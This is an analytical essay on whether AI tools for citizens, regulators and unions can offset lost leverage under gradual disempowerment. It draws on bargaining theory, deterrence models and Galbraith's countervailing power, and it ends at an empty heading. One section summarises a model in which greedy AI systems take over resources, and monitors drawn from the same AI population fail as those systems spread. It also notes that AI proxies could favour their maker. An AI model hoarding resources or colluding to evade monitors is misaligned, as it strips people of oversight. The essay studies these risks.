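# Whether AI tools for citizens, regulators and unions can offset their lost leverage

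## The claim that AI also strengthens those who check power

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could slowly lose influence over their governments, economies and cultures as AI systems take over work and decisions one task at a time. Institutions would come to depend less on the people whose work and consent used to keep them running. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Firms automate because their competitors do, and ministries automate to save money, so people could lose influence over both without ever having an obvious moment to object.

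A common reply is that AI also helps those who check power. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can get a legal letter drafted for free. A regulator with a small staff can search a million documents, and a campaign group can coordinate supporters it could not previously reach. If AI makes a country richer, the country can spend some of that money on inspectors and courts. The dispute is over whether these gains make up for the lost leverage.

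Here, a corrector is anyone who tries to check a more powerful body, such as a citizen, regulator, union, journalist or campaign group. A delegator is a firm or government that hands work or decisions to AI systems. One body can be both. For example, a tax authority that automates its audits is a delegator from the taxpayer's point of view and a corrector when it pursues a multinational.

### Why institutions served people in the first place

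*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave the argument its name, observes that modern economies and states give people a fair amount of what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people exercise explicit control by voting, boycotting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. A state that needs recruits, taxpayers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them willing to comply. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so an economy that ignored people would have run out of workers and customers. Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than explicit control, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a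 society without it.

AI makes employers and governments less dependent on people's work. If software can do the strikers' jobs, a strike costs the employer less, and the paper lists "unions losing leverage" among the expected effects. If taxes on AI profits fill the treasury, the government has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive or content. The paper compares this to the position of states that live on oil revenue. Automated surveillance and weapons likewise weaken the bargaining position of soldiers and police. Elections could go on as before while governments faced weaker consequences for ignoring the results. The effects also compound, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier.

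Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be comfortable and well equipped but still have less influence. They give the example of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which digital media and modern tools have made more productive and better connected than before, but which remain marginal within the states around them. Useful AI tools, even if everyone has them, therefore do not refute the hypothesis.

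All of this is theory. The paper does not measure disempowerment, though it calls for other researchers to develop ways to do so. The full version of the argument also assumes AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work.

The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues has also drawn criticism for leaving out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain feedback that speeds the decline and none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, organised interests and sometimes open conflict changed how people used new technologies. The complaint is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether states, markets and culture would restrain one another. They answer that each attempt at restraint tends to move the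 problem elsewhere. But they support this with argument and historical illustrations, such as the tobacco industry's lobbying, and Jedlička is right that this settles little. His own case rests on analogies that he calls heuristic, and it shows at most that opposition will exist. Whether the opposition wins anything depends partly on what AI does for it.

### The reply and the people who make it

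Before most people had used a chatbot, lawyers and computer scientists were already arguing that AI could also strengthen those who check power. Lippi, Contissa and colleagues (2020), in *The Force Awakens*, proposed AI tools for consumers and their organisations as a "counter-power" to business. In earlier work they had found that all the big online platforms used unfair terms in their consumer contracts, although regulations forbade them. One likely reason, they thought, was that enforcement agencies lacked the resources to analyse so many contracts. Consumers do not read them either. The meditation app Headspace, for example, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration by writing to a given address within 30 days, but customers who did not read that clause would not know they could. A program that could analyse thousands of contracts would help both agencies and consumers. *Consumer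 Protection Requires Artificial Intelligence* describes the opening for such tools as a gap between "law in the books and law in action".

The case for monitoring is similar to the case for legal analysis. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) treats citizens as "accountability agents" who question and contest what officials do, and argues that conversational AI could help them read official messages critically and participate more fully in oversight. It cites evidence that virtual assistants made citizens more willing to deal with public agencies, especially citizens already at ease with digital tools. This slightly weakens the reply, since those citizens presumably needed the help least.

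*Puppets or partners?* (2026) examines "cyborg propaganda", coordinated campaigns in which real people post messages that AI has helped to write. The article presents a case for such campaigns. They could do for citizens what a labour union does for workers, and they could help people who hold an opinion but lack the rhetorical skill to persuade others. Dissidents might use AI to phrase opposition in ways that slip past censors. However, the article also points out that a regime could use the same methods to manufacture displays of loyalty, and it concludes that the technology may concentrate power further among incumbents.

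The most hopeful writing is about deliberation. The legal scholar Papadaki (2025), in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?*, argues that language models could give a voice to people who have so far taken part in politics only by voting, and to some, such as recent immigrants and children, who have barely taken part at all. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, imagines a legislature in which millions of AI proxies, each trained on one person's views, debate and vote. It adds many caveats, including that a proxy might misunderstand its owner, favour the company that built it or be hacked, and that citizens who leave the arguing to software may forget how to do it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* objects that when AI stands in for people who never take part, they get no further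 say in how it represents them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation.

Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, to redistribute income and to subsidise human participation in important sectors, though they expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a levy on AI use and warns that legislatures should pass it before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. If the tax has to pass while voters can still insist on it, then AI wealth will not pay for oversight unless someone already has the leverage to tax it.

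The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the most ambitious version of the reply in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). He proposes giving every person an AI representative that is loyal only to them and competitive with anyone else's. It could invest their savings as well as other investors do. It could also warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that they were about to lose control of a democracy. To make such representatives available, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let third parties retrain their models, so that suppliers compete over how faithfully a model serves its user. He thinks this would resolve most of the problem if it happened before people lost their power. Greenblatt says he wrote the essay in about an hour and a half. However, Kulveit and colleagues also include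 "AI delegates who can advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" among their remedies.

The argument depends mostly on its condition about timing, because a representative helps people to use the power they have now. Greenblatt does not claim that it would create power for someone who has none, and readers of the essay questioned this point. One asked what a representative could do for a menial worker whom robots outclass, since the worker has nothing to bargain with. The same reader doubted that there would ever be a good moment for the plan, because while models are mediocre, results depend on the user's skill and spare time, which favours corporate legal teams; once models are good enough for the user's skill not to matter, the worker is already dispensable. Another asked whether states and corporations would have representatives too, and stronger ones, a doubt Kulveit has developed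 about personal AI representatives. In Greenblatt's defence, a further commenter objected to treating "the powers that be" as one group, since powerful factions fight each other and some may want to strengthen the protections that others want to dismantle.

Some legal scholars think people need no new tools to keep their power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), answers the objection about disempowerment by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The disagreement is over what gives a vote its force. Constitutions and habits may be enough to make officials obey election results, or much of a vote's force may come from the voter's usefulness as a worker, taxpayer and soldier, as Kulveit and colleagues believe. The historical record does not separate the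 two explanations very well, because nearly every electorate so far has consisted of people whom the state also needed.

### Capability and leverage

A tenant's flat has had no heating since November. Within a minute, a chatbot writes her a complaint that cites the right section of the housing code, sets a deadline and names the tribunal she can go to. This raises her capability, meaning what a corrector can find out, write, analyse or organise. But she has nowhere else to live, and the landlord knows it. If he ignores the letter, she will stay and keep paying rent. So far she has gained no leverage, meaning the power to make the other side worse off for refusing, for example by striking, voting, suing, fining or withholding taxes.

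Capability sometimes turns into leverage, so nobody can settle the dispute by definition. Suppose a tenant uses a chatbot to write to her landlord about her cold flat. Her letter is a serious threat if the tribunal fines landlords promptly and tenants used to lose only because they could not fill in the forms. The chatbot might also help her organise forty neighbours to withhold their rent together. In both cases, the leverage depends on something outside the software, either the tribunal's power to impose a fine or the landlord's need for rent. Without either, a better letter will not get her flat heated. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, these sources of leverage will weaken because the institutions behind them will need people less.

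The landlord can also use a chatbot to draft his refusals and help him screen out applicants who look likely to complain.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) draws a similar distinction between "functional empowerment", where a government's AI helps citizens with daily tasks, and "democratic empowerment", where citizens take part in designing the systems. It warns of "participation washing", in which people take part but have no influence, and reports that much of the literature is reluctant to deal with political power. People who argue that AI also strengthens those who check power tend to blur this distinction. Lippi and colleagues, for example, call for more "factual power" for consumers, by which they mean both knowledge of the law and the market and the ability to act on that knowledge. AI plainly helps with the knowledge, but consumers can act on it effectively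 only if the other side has something to lose.

### Three questions to ask of any tool

A tool could offset lost leverage only if it does well on each of these:

1. Did it raise capability? The comparison is between what its users could do with it and what they could do without it, or with whatever help they had before.
2. Did the other side change its conduct? The landlord repairs the heating, the agency reverses the decision, the polluter stops. A politer reply does not count. Conduct can also change for the worse, as when an office that receives too many good complaints closes the channel through which they arrive.
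3. Did the other side gain more from the same technology? A union that doubles its research capacity may still lose ground to an employer whose need for union members has halved.

Much of the advocacy for these tools considers only what they enable users to do, not whether users gain power relative to the other side. Users can win individual cases while their side loses ground overall. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a government and its people as restricting each other, the people by voting and the government by, for example, limiting speech. Those in power are better able to use AI for their own ends, so one party's control can grow at the other's expense. The same paper cites a count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. A citizen, regulator or union that relies on a leading model may well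 be renting it from the same supplier as the institution it is trying to check, with a smaller budget.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions. Theory can show under what assumptions a better-equipped but weaker party gains or loses, though not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate what a tool adds to its user's performance, since researchers can assign it at random, but the opponent in an experiment seldom has much at stake or months to adapt. Official records cover large numbers of cases with real stakes. They can show a surge in claims or complaints and sometimes how many succeeded, but they leave it uncertain which ones AI helped to write. The best evidence on changes in conduct comes from field studies that compare polluters or firms under observation with similar ones that were not, though these studies tend to cover one programme in one place. A court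 case shows in detail who forced whom to do what, and with which legal power, but disputes that reach a judgment are atypical. Surveys and spending figures can be used to compare how fast each side is adopting AI, but they provide little evidence of what either side gained from its spending.

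## What bargaining theory says about better tools and weaker leverage

Bargaining theory predicts how two parties will divide the gains from a deal that benefits both. Much of it builds on a solution the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, in which the division depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this idea to humanity and advanced AI, but the idea is easier to follow with one worker and one firm.

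Suppose that a worker and a firm can make $100 an hour together. If they fail to agree, she can earn $20 an hour elsewhere and the firm can make $30 an hour without her. These are their outside options. Together they make $50 more than they would apart, and that $50 is what they bargain over. Write S for what they make together, d_w and d_f for the outside options of the worker and the firm, and b for the worker's bargaining skill on a scale from 0 to 1. She gets:

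d_w + b(S − d_w − d_f)

Skill here means anything that helps in the negotiation, such as patience, preparation and speed. If her skill is 0.4, she gets 20 + 0.4 × 50, or $40 an hour. An AI tool that prepares her for the negotiation might raise her skill to 0.5. Then the firm buys software that can do most of her job, which raises the firm's outside option to $70.

| Situation | Firm's outside option | Worker's skill | Worker gets | Firm gets |
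|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30 | 0.4 | $40 | $60 |
| She has the tool | $30 | 0.5 | $45 | $55 |
| The firm can automate | $70 | 0.5 | $25 | $75 |
| She negotiates perfectly | $70 | 1 | $30 | $70 |

Even a perfect negotiator in her position would now earn less than she did before she had the tool, because skill only affects how the two sides split what the deal adds. When the deal added $50 an hour, a 0.1 increase in skill earned her another $5 an hour. Now that the deal adds only $10, the same increase earns her $1. In Mohseni's model, a party that cares nothing for the other gives up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without the other's cooperation. That fraction has fallen from 70% to 30% for this firm.

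Automation could also make the firm more productive. If the software doubles what the firm makes, with or without her, the totals become $200 and $140, and she is back at $40 an hour. She is as well off as before but has less influence, because she now gets 20% of the total instead of 40%. She does much better if the software makes her more productive without replacing her. With S at $140 and the firm's outside option still at $30, she would get $65.

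Tools can also change the outside options, and they may be worth more when they do. Suppose she and her colleagues use AI to organise a credible strike, which would cut what the firm makes without a deal from $70 to $50. With skill of 0.5 she then gets $35, more than she would get with perfect skill but without the strike threat.

The formula probably understates the value of tools that inform, since it assumes that both sides know all the numbers. Before automation, the firm might have convinced her that it could make $50 without her when it could really make $30. She would then have settled for $32 instead of $40, so a tool that read the firm's accounts and exposed the bluff would have been worth $8 an hour to her. The tool loses this value after automation because the firm no longer needs to bluff.

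### When better detection changes conduct

Regulators mostly threaten instead of bargaining. A firm that thinks only of money obeys a rule when:

chance of detection × chance of enforcement × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a firm can gain $15,000 by breaking a rule that carries a $100,000 fine. If inspectors detect 5% of violations and always enforce, the expected penalty is $5,000 and the firm breaks the rule. If better monitoring raises detection to 20%, the expected penalty rises to $20,000 and the firm complies. This is the clearest case in which AI could strengthen those who check power, because better detection alone changes the firm's behavior.

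But it depends on enforcement. If the agency fines only one in five of the violators it detects, the expected penalty is $4,000 and the firm keeps cheating. At 20% detection, the agency would have to fine more than 75% of the violators it detects to deter this firm. Some firms with less to gain from cheating would stop, because even with weak enforcement the expected penalty has risen from $1,000 to $4,000.

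Better detection can also lower the share of detected violations that an agency pursues. Suppose an industry commits 1,000 violations a year and the agency has enough lawyers to pursue 50. At 5% detection, the agency finds 50 cases and pursues them all. At 20%, it finds 200 but still pursues 50, so a violator's chance of a fine stays at 5%. The agency can choose the worst 50, but it needs more lawyers, or faster ones, to deter more firms.

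The same arithmetic applies to people who enforce their own rights in court. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, found that complaints flagged as probably AI-written contained more citations but succeeded no more often.

Mohseni derives a similar condition for AI systems themselves. In the model, some systems leave people a share of resources while greedy ones keep everything, and systems with more resources spread faster. The greedy systems take over unless their expected penalty (the chance of being caught times the fraction of their resources they then lose) is at least the share that the others give up. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as the greedy systems spread. For example, if the other systems give up 20% and the expected penalty starts at 40%, the penalty no longer holds the greedy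 systems back once they make up half of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population, but this is hard for a regulator that gets its AI tools from the companies it regulates.

### Contests in which both sides have the tool

The result of a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign often depends on each side's relative effort. In the simplest model, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A tenants' group that puts in 1 unit against a developer's 9 wins 10% of the time. If AI doubles what both sides can do, the contest is 2 against 18 and the tenants still win 10% of the time. If only the tenants have the tool, they win about 18% of the time.

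Two changes to the model favour the weaker side. The first is diminishing returns: a developer's ninth expert witness may add little to the first eight. If effort counts only by its square root, the contest is effectively 1 against 3 and the tenants win 25% of the time. The second is a fixed amount of help, whatever the user's budget. If AI gives each side the equivalent of 5 extra units, the contest is 6 against 14 and the tenants win 30% of the time.

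Much therefore depends on whether a richer side can keep buying better results. A free chatbot that drafts a competent letter for everyone resembles the fixed amount, while a system that produces better arguments as its owner pays for more computation multiplies the owner's existing advantage.

### Kulveit's objection to personal AI representatives

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects that money will still buy better results. He asks whether companies and states would also have AI representatives like the ones Greenblatt proposes for every person. He thinks it would be strange if every citizen had a loyal AI and the US government had none. If everyone has one, those who pay for more computation will have stronger ones.

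A big company can already afford better lawyers than its customers can. Kulveit thinks AI would still change the balance, because companies currently rely on human brains, just as individuals do. A company may be able to do no better than its cleverest employee, whom a customer can sometimes outsmart. Human ability therefore limits what the company's money can buy, much like the diminishing returns in the contest above. AI could remove that limit. A customer with a cheap model would then face a company running the best model at full power, and Kulveit expects the customer to lose.

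He also expects companies to coordinate better. Today information gets lost between a company's departments, and managers struggle to keep thousands of employees working to one plan. The company's AI systems could share all their information with each other. The AI systems representing citizens would serve millions of people who want different things, so they might fail to act together even if each was as capable as any of the company's.

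Kulveit concludes that personal representatives would help "at the margin" and that people also need a state committed to empowering them. He presents the claim about unequal models as a bet. He wants a theory of how differences in reasoning power affect the deals parties reach, and says a lack of money forced his group to cut back its experiments on bargaining between AI systems.

Some readers thought he underrated the representatives. One reply to *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argued that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not have all the coordinating power. This is a fair point about neighbours who all want the same factory to stop polluting, but it is weaker when applied to a whole electorate. Another reader proposed that the government run an equally powerful AI for every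 citizen and let the AIs debate in a giant parliament. That would fix the inequality between representatives, but the same reader thought the government would also have to ban privately run representatives, or rich and reckless people would pull ahead. The proposal therefore needs a state already willing to act against its most powerful citizens.

### Krier's case for bargaining through AI agents

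Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), is much more hopeful about coordination. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier expects personal AI agents to do most of this very cheaply. The UK research agency ARIA has published a plan for a similar programme, in which Obadia (2026) envisages agents as people's "faithful representatives".

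In one of Krier's examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the AI agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition that names a single price. To stop any one resident from holding out for a fortune, each could privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software would combine these sums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. This answers part of Kulveit's argument, because a coalition does more than improve the residents' negotiating skill. It also prevents the factory from dealing with them one at a time.

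On inequality, Krier suggests that governments or charities could pay for basic agents for poor people, as they pay for public defenders. He also expects prices to keep falling, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The phone comparison holds only if spending more than a modest amount on an AI agent brings almost no improvement. If better models and longer computation keep producing better deals, people with subsidised basic agents will still lose out to people with expensive ones.

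The larger difficulty is who starts with which rights. Suppose the extra emissions are worth $50,000 to the factory and would cost the residents $80,000. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory won't pay the $80,000 or more they would want for giving it up, so the air stays clean. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents might pay it $60,000 to stop. The air is just as clean, but the residents are $60,000 poorer, and if they can't raise the money, they breathe the fumes. Agents make either deal easier to reach, but the starting rights still determine who pays.

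Krier accepts this. He calls the starting rights a constitutional choice, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics, and says the state must enforce the contracts. He also accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. His remedies include public records of deals and automated audits of officials, which would make abuse politically damaging. But abuse is politically damaging only to rulers who still need public support, and the gradual disempowerment argument is that they will need it less.

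Bargaining may also fail to address some harms at all. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose automation hurts other firms through the market for their products. When workers bargain for severance pay, automation becomes less profitable for their own employer, so it automates less. But much of the harm falls on other firms, whose remaining workers still get their wages and have no claim to negotiate over. The firms could in principle agree to automate less, but the paper finds that they could not hold such a large coalition together. AI agents might make the agreement easier to negotiate, but each firm would still do best by automating while the others held back. The paper therefore concludes that the remedy has to change each firm's incentive directly rather than rely on voluntary agreement.

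### If AI spreads slowly

The result in the wage example depended on the firm's outside option rising from $30 to $70. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this will happen soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because firms have to reorganise themselves around it. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, and factories gained much from it only after their owners had redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in charge of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of telling it what to do and checking the results. If a firm needs many people for this work, it can't do without its workforce.

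The essay also gives a reason to expect diminishing returns. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, the company with the most expensive model would gain little from it. But they made that prediction in early 2025 and models have become far more capable since, so a union would be unwise to depend on it.

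Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, human control of AI does not mean control by the people who are losing leverage. A firm that replaces a hundred clerks with ten supervisors remains under human control and no longer needs the clerks. Mohseni likewise says of his own model that, if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that concentrated power, inequality and mass surveillance become more important concerns if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations will use it to advance their own interests.

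*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) concludes that advanced AI will not by default get consumers the legal results they want at a lower cost. One of the three obstacles it identifies is adversarial dynamics, meaning that a litigant's opponent can use AI too. Slow adoption would mean that firms and governments need workers and citizens for longer, and what workers and citizens gain from that time depends on how they use it.

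### When capability turns into leverage

A corrector needs something that the other side can't easily get elsewhere, or the power to do harm that the other side would notice. Mohseni shows that when a buyer can choose between several identical groups, each group ends up with no more than it would get without a deal, however badly the buyer needs what they sell. To get more, the groups have to stop undercutting each other, and AI can help with that. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that trusted bodies hold the data of large groups of people and decide which companies may use it, because the pooled data would carry bargaining power that no individual has. The members would then depend on the body that bargains for them. In Mohseni's computed example, a small group that controls something AI needs stays better off than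 it was before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else needs the AI to care about them much earlier.

The tool also has to supply what its users lack. If a union's members already know they are underpaid but are afraid to strike, the union gains little from another analysis of the company's accounts and might gain a lot from a strike fund.

To offset lost leverage in a contest, an AI tool must help citizens, regulators or unions more than it helps their opponents, and the opponents must not be able to switch it off. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could give users new leverage over online platforms by making it easier to leave, compare contracts and complain together. Easier exit improves the user's outside option, which makes this one of the more promising uses. But the paper also describes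 how platforms can block or degrade such agents, often in secret, and proposes that the law allow this only to prevent concrete harms.

Finally, correctors have to secure lasting terms while they still have leverage. Suppose the worker with the AI tool, who gets $45 an hour, sees the automation coming. The firm could promise to keep paying her $45, but once it can make $70 without her and only $55 by keeping the promise, it will break the promise unless someone can stop it. Mohseni finds the same problem in any bargain with a party whose power is growing, and advises building binding commitments before that party grows strong. The worker would need a contract that a court will enforce, and her best chance of getting one is while the firm still makes only $30 without her.

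## Whether opposing power arises by itself

A strike threat, like the one that helped the worker in the wage example, needs organisation. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that people tend to organise wherever someone has power over them. He called the result countervailing power, meaning organised power that develops on one side of a market to oppose power on the other. If he was right, the companies that gain most from AI will also provoke the strongest opposition, and AI tools will speed up a response that would happen anyway.

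Economists before Galbraith mostly expected a firm's rivals to restrain it, because a mill that overcharged would lose its customers to another mill. By 1950, however, a few large firms dominated many American industries and had tacitly stopped competing on price. Galbraith thought that customers and suppliers now restrained them instead. He gives two reasons in the book's central chapter, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001). People who deal with a powerful firm need protection from it, and they can expect a reward for organising, because such a firm makes extra profit and a strong opponent can take a share.

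Galbraith's clearest case is the steel industry. In the early 1920s American steelworkers still had a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour shift every fortnight. A customer who disliked the price of steel could buy elsewhere or do without, but a steelworker usually couldn't move and needed work. Galbraith thinks the steelworkers' union owed more to the companies' power than to its leaders' talent for organising. The prospect of a reward helps to explain why unions were strongest in industries such as cars, steel and rubber, where large corporations had profits to share, and almost absent from farming, where most employers had none. The exception was California, where large farms did have power over their workers and the workers kept trying to organise.

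Retail chains opposed manufacturers in much the same way. A grocery chain such as A&P could make its own goods or give one supplier all its business in return for a lower price. More often it kept suppliers uncertain about the next order. American farmers formed cooperatives to buy their supplies, and in Scandinavia consumers' cooperatives did what the chains did in the United States.

Galbraith admitted exceptions. Small housebuilders never gained any power over the firms that sold them materials, and carmakers avoided powerful retailers by controlling their own distribution. He also thought bargaining power rose and fell with demand, so even the strongest union lost some of it in a recession. Automation could weaken a union in the same way but permanently, just when its members had more need to organise and a richer employer to bargain with.

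### What the Wagner Act did for unions

Galbraith expected some groups to need government help in building opposing power. Michael Lind, in Persuasion's *Bring Back Countervailing Power*, quotes Galbraith's view that supporting countervailing power had become "perhaps the major peacetime function of the Federal Government". Meissner (1953), reviewing Galbraith's book in *John Kenneth Galbraith*, likewise found no blind faith in an automatic balance.

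The main American example is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, usually called the Wagner Act. It banned employers from firing workers for union activity and required them to bargain with a union that most of their workers had chosen. Domhoff writes in *The Rise and Fall of Labor Unions In The U.S.* that the Act was supposed to put the power of government behind the right to organise. Millions of workers then joined the new industrial unions. Skocpol (1980) describes how the federal government became a "broker state" that brought organised labour and commercial farmers into national bargaining.

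But workers had organised before they had the law. Klare (1978) notes that Congress passed the Act after the great strikes of 1934. Plotke (2008), in *The Wagner Act, Again*, credits its passage to progressive liberals allied with a mass labour movement. He argues that the Act played a major part in the rise of the industrial unions, though he acknowledges that scholars still disagree about whether it made any difference. On his account, workers needed the law to build lasting unions, and the strength they already had helped them win it. Workers whom AI had made dispensable would have only votes and allies to help them win such a law.

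They could not count on the government to take their side. In a passage Bunk quotes, Galbraith predicted that American politics would increasingly divide over whether to support countervailing power. Meissner's main objection was that powerful groups often try to take over the government and then suppress their opponents. He was thinking of fascist and communist revolutions, but an industry that captures its regulator does something similar on a smaller scale.

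A legal right can also lose value as the economy changes. Lind points out that the Wagner Act lets workers organise only one site at a time unless the employer agrees to something wider. This is slow at a company with thousands of coffee shops.

### Who keeps the gains

The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith had explained neither why opposing power should appear nor why consumers should benefit from it. When a dominant manufacturer faces a giant retailer, the two may simply split the profit between them.

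Later research mostly supports Stigler about consumers. Gaudin (2017), in *Vertical Bargaining and Retail Competition*, models a manufacturer that negotiates with several retailers. When the retailers become fewer and larger, they often pay less for their goods, but shoppers generally don't, because the retailers also face less competition. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a review for the American Antitrust Institute, describes the same pattern in health care. Some studies found that hospitals charged less where a few big insurers dominated the market, but patients' premiums rose anyway. By contrast, Kirkwood (2012), in *Powerful Buyers and Merger Enforcement*, argues that large buyers who play strong suppliers off against each other often bring prices down for consumers, though he lists ten situations in which a merger that creates such a buyer would do harm. Even Galbraith's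 own example, A&P, had a mixed record, since it lost a government antitrust case, as Noll (2004) notes in *“Buyer Power” and Economic Policy*.

The objection applies less to unions. Alexander, who is generally hostile to the idea of countervailing power, accepts that it reliably helps the people who exercise it. If steelworkers win higher wages, they keep them. The objection matters more when somebody else bargains on people's behalf, as a supermarket does or the supplier of an AI assistant might. Galbraith's retailers passed on their savings because a rival could open a shop and undercut them. A company whose AI negotiates phone contracts for millions of users would have the same reason to pass on its savings, but only as long as those users could easily switch to another assistant.

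### Why large groups often fail to organise

The other half of Stigler's complaint was about why opposing power should appear. Galbraith did have an answer in need and reward, but plenty of people who need protection, and would profit from organising, never do it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everyone in a group will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it, each of them does better by leaving the cost to the others. This is free riding. A selfish member will pay for the whole benefit alone only if:

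member's share × group's total gain > total cost

Suppose a phone company has overcharged 1,000 customers by $100 each, and a lawsuit to recover everyone's money would cost $20,000. Together the customers would be $80,000 better off if somebody sued. But each would get back only $100, so nobody will spend $20,000 to sue. An organiser could ask everyone for $20, but each customer can refuse and still get the refund if enough others pay. If the company had instead overcharged four businesses by $25,000 each, any one of them would gain by suing alone.

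This is why an industry with a few firms can usually lobby more easily than the public. Olson thought large groups organise only if they can compel people to contribute or offer members something that outsiders don't get. American unions often relied on compulsory membership, and the Wagner Act let employers agree to hire only union members. Farm organisations attracted members with insurance and other services. Olson's explanation covers some of the same cases as Galbraith's, but it suggests that opposing power is much less likely to arise by itself.

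However, Olson's theory predicts less collective action than actually occurs. People vote, donate and go on strike even when it would be in their own interest not to, and workers went on strike in 1934 without the protection of the Wagner Act. Anger and loyalty can overcome free riding for a time, but a movement that depends on them may struggle to last for years.

### Galbraith's later pessimism

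Galbraith himself became less hopeful. According to The New York Review of Books, *The Affluent Society* (1958) did not claim that the economy had an internal balancing mechanism, and left the remedy to deliberate public intervention. Miliband's *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism* (1968) says that *The New Industrial State* (1967) discarded countervailing power altogether. Galbraith now thought that unions were declining, that advertising shaped what consumers wanted, and that the state served the goals of the big corporations. The 500 largest industrial companies held well over two-thirds of American manufacturing assets.

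Galbraith still thought the owners of these companies were restrained, but now by people inside the company. He believed real decisions had passed to a large body of engineers, analysts and other specialists. Miliband, a Marxist critic, called this "unmitigated nonsense" and argued that experts mostly work out how to carry out policies their superiors have chosen. If Galbraith was right, though, AI that replaced the specialists would remove this restraint as well.

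Galbraith (1993) still reasserted the core thesis of *American Capitalism* in a new introduction to the book, and in 2001 he conceded only that he had carried it "somewhat to the extreme". His changes of mind suggest, without refuting the theory, that the balance he saw in 1952 owed a good deal to its period, when unions were strong and the government had recently helped strengthen them.

### A race between state and society

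Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), apply a similar idea to whole countries. They argue that freedom needs a state strong enough to enforce laws and a society organised enough to control the state. Each has to keep growing stronger, because if either stops, the other outgrows it. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run as fast as she can to stay in place. In ancient Athens, for example, Cleisthenes built up the institutions of government while citizens gained the power to vote an overly powerful politician into ten years of exile.

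Acemoglu and Robinson also have a mathematical version, in which the state and society each decide how much to invest in their own strength. They invest most when they are evenly matched, because a little extra effort can then decide who prevails. A side that has fallen far behind tends to give up, since catching up would take more effort than it is worth. In this model, greater power provokes greater opposition, as Galbraith expected, but only while the opponents still have a chance. A tool that keeps citizens close behind their government could therefore help them far more than the same tool given to them later.

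The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Historians can infer that Athenian society was strong from its success in restraining its leaders, but there is no agreed way to measure a society's strength in advance. The theory also does not guarantee that society will keep up with the state, especially one that needs its citizens less.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and proposes checks and balances among all four, modelled on the separation of powers and federalism. This may be useful if AI systems come to act independently, but for now it risks hiding who holds the power. When a bank's software refuses a loan, for example, the applicant's dispute is with the bank. *The Digital Gorilla* also says that its proposals presuppose a government capable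 of distributing power, which gradual disempowerment would erode. The proposal to bargain collectively over people's data is closer to Galbraith's idea.

### What cheap AI changes for people trying to organise

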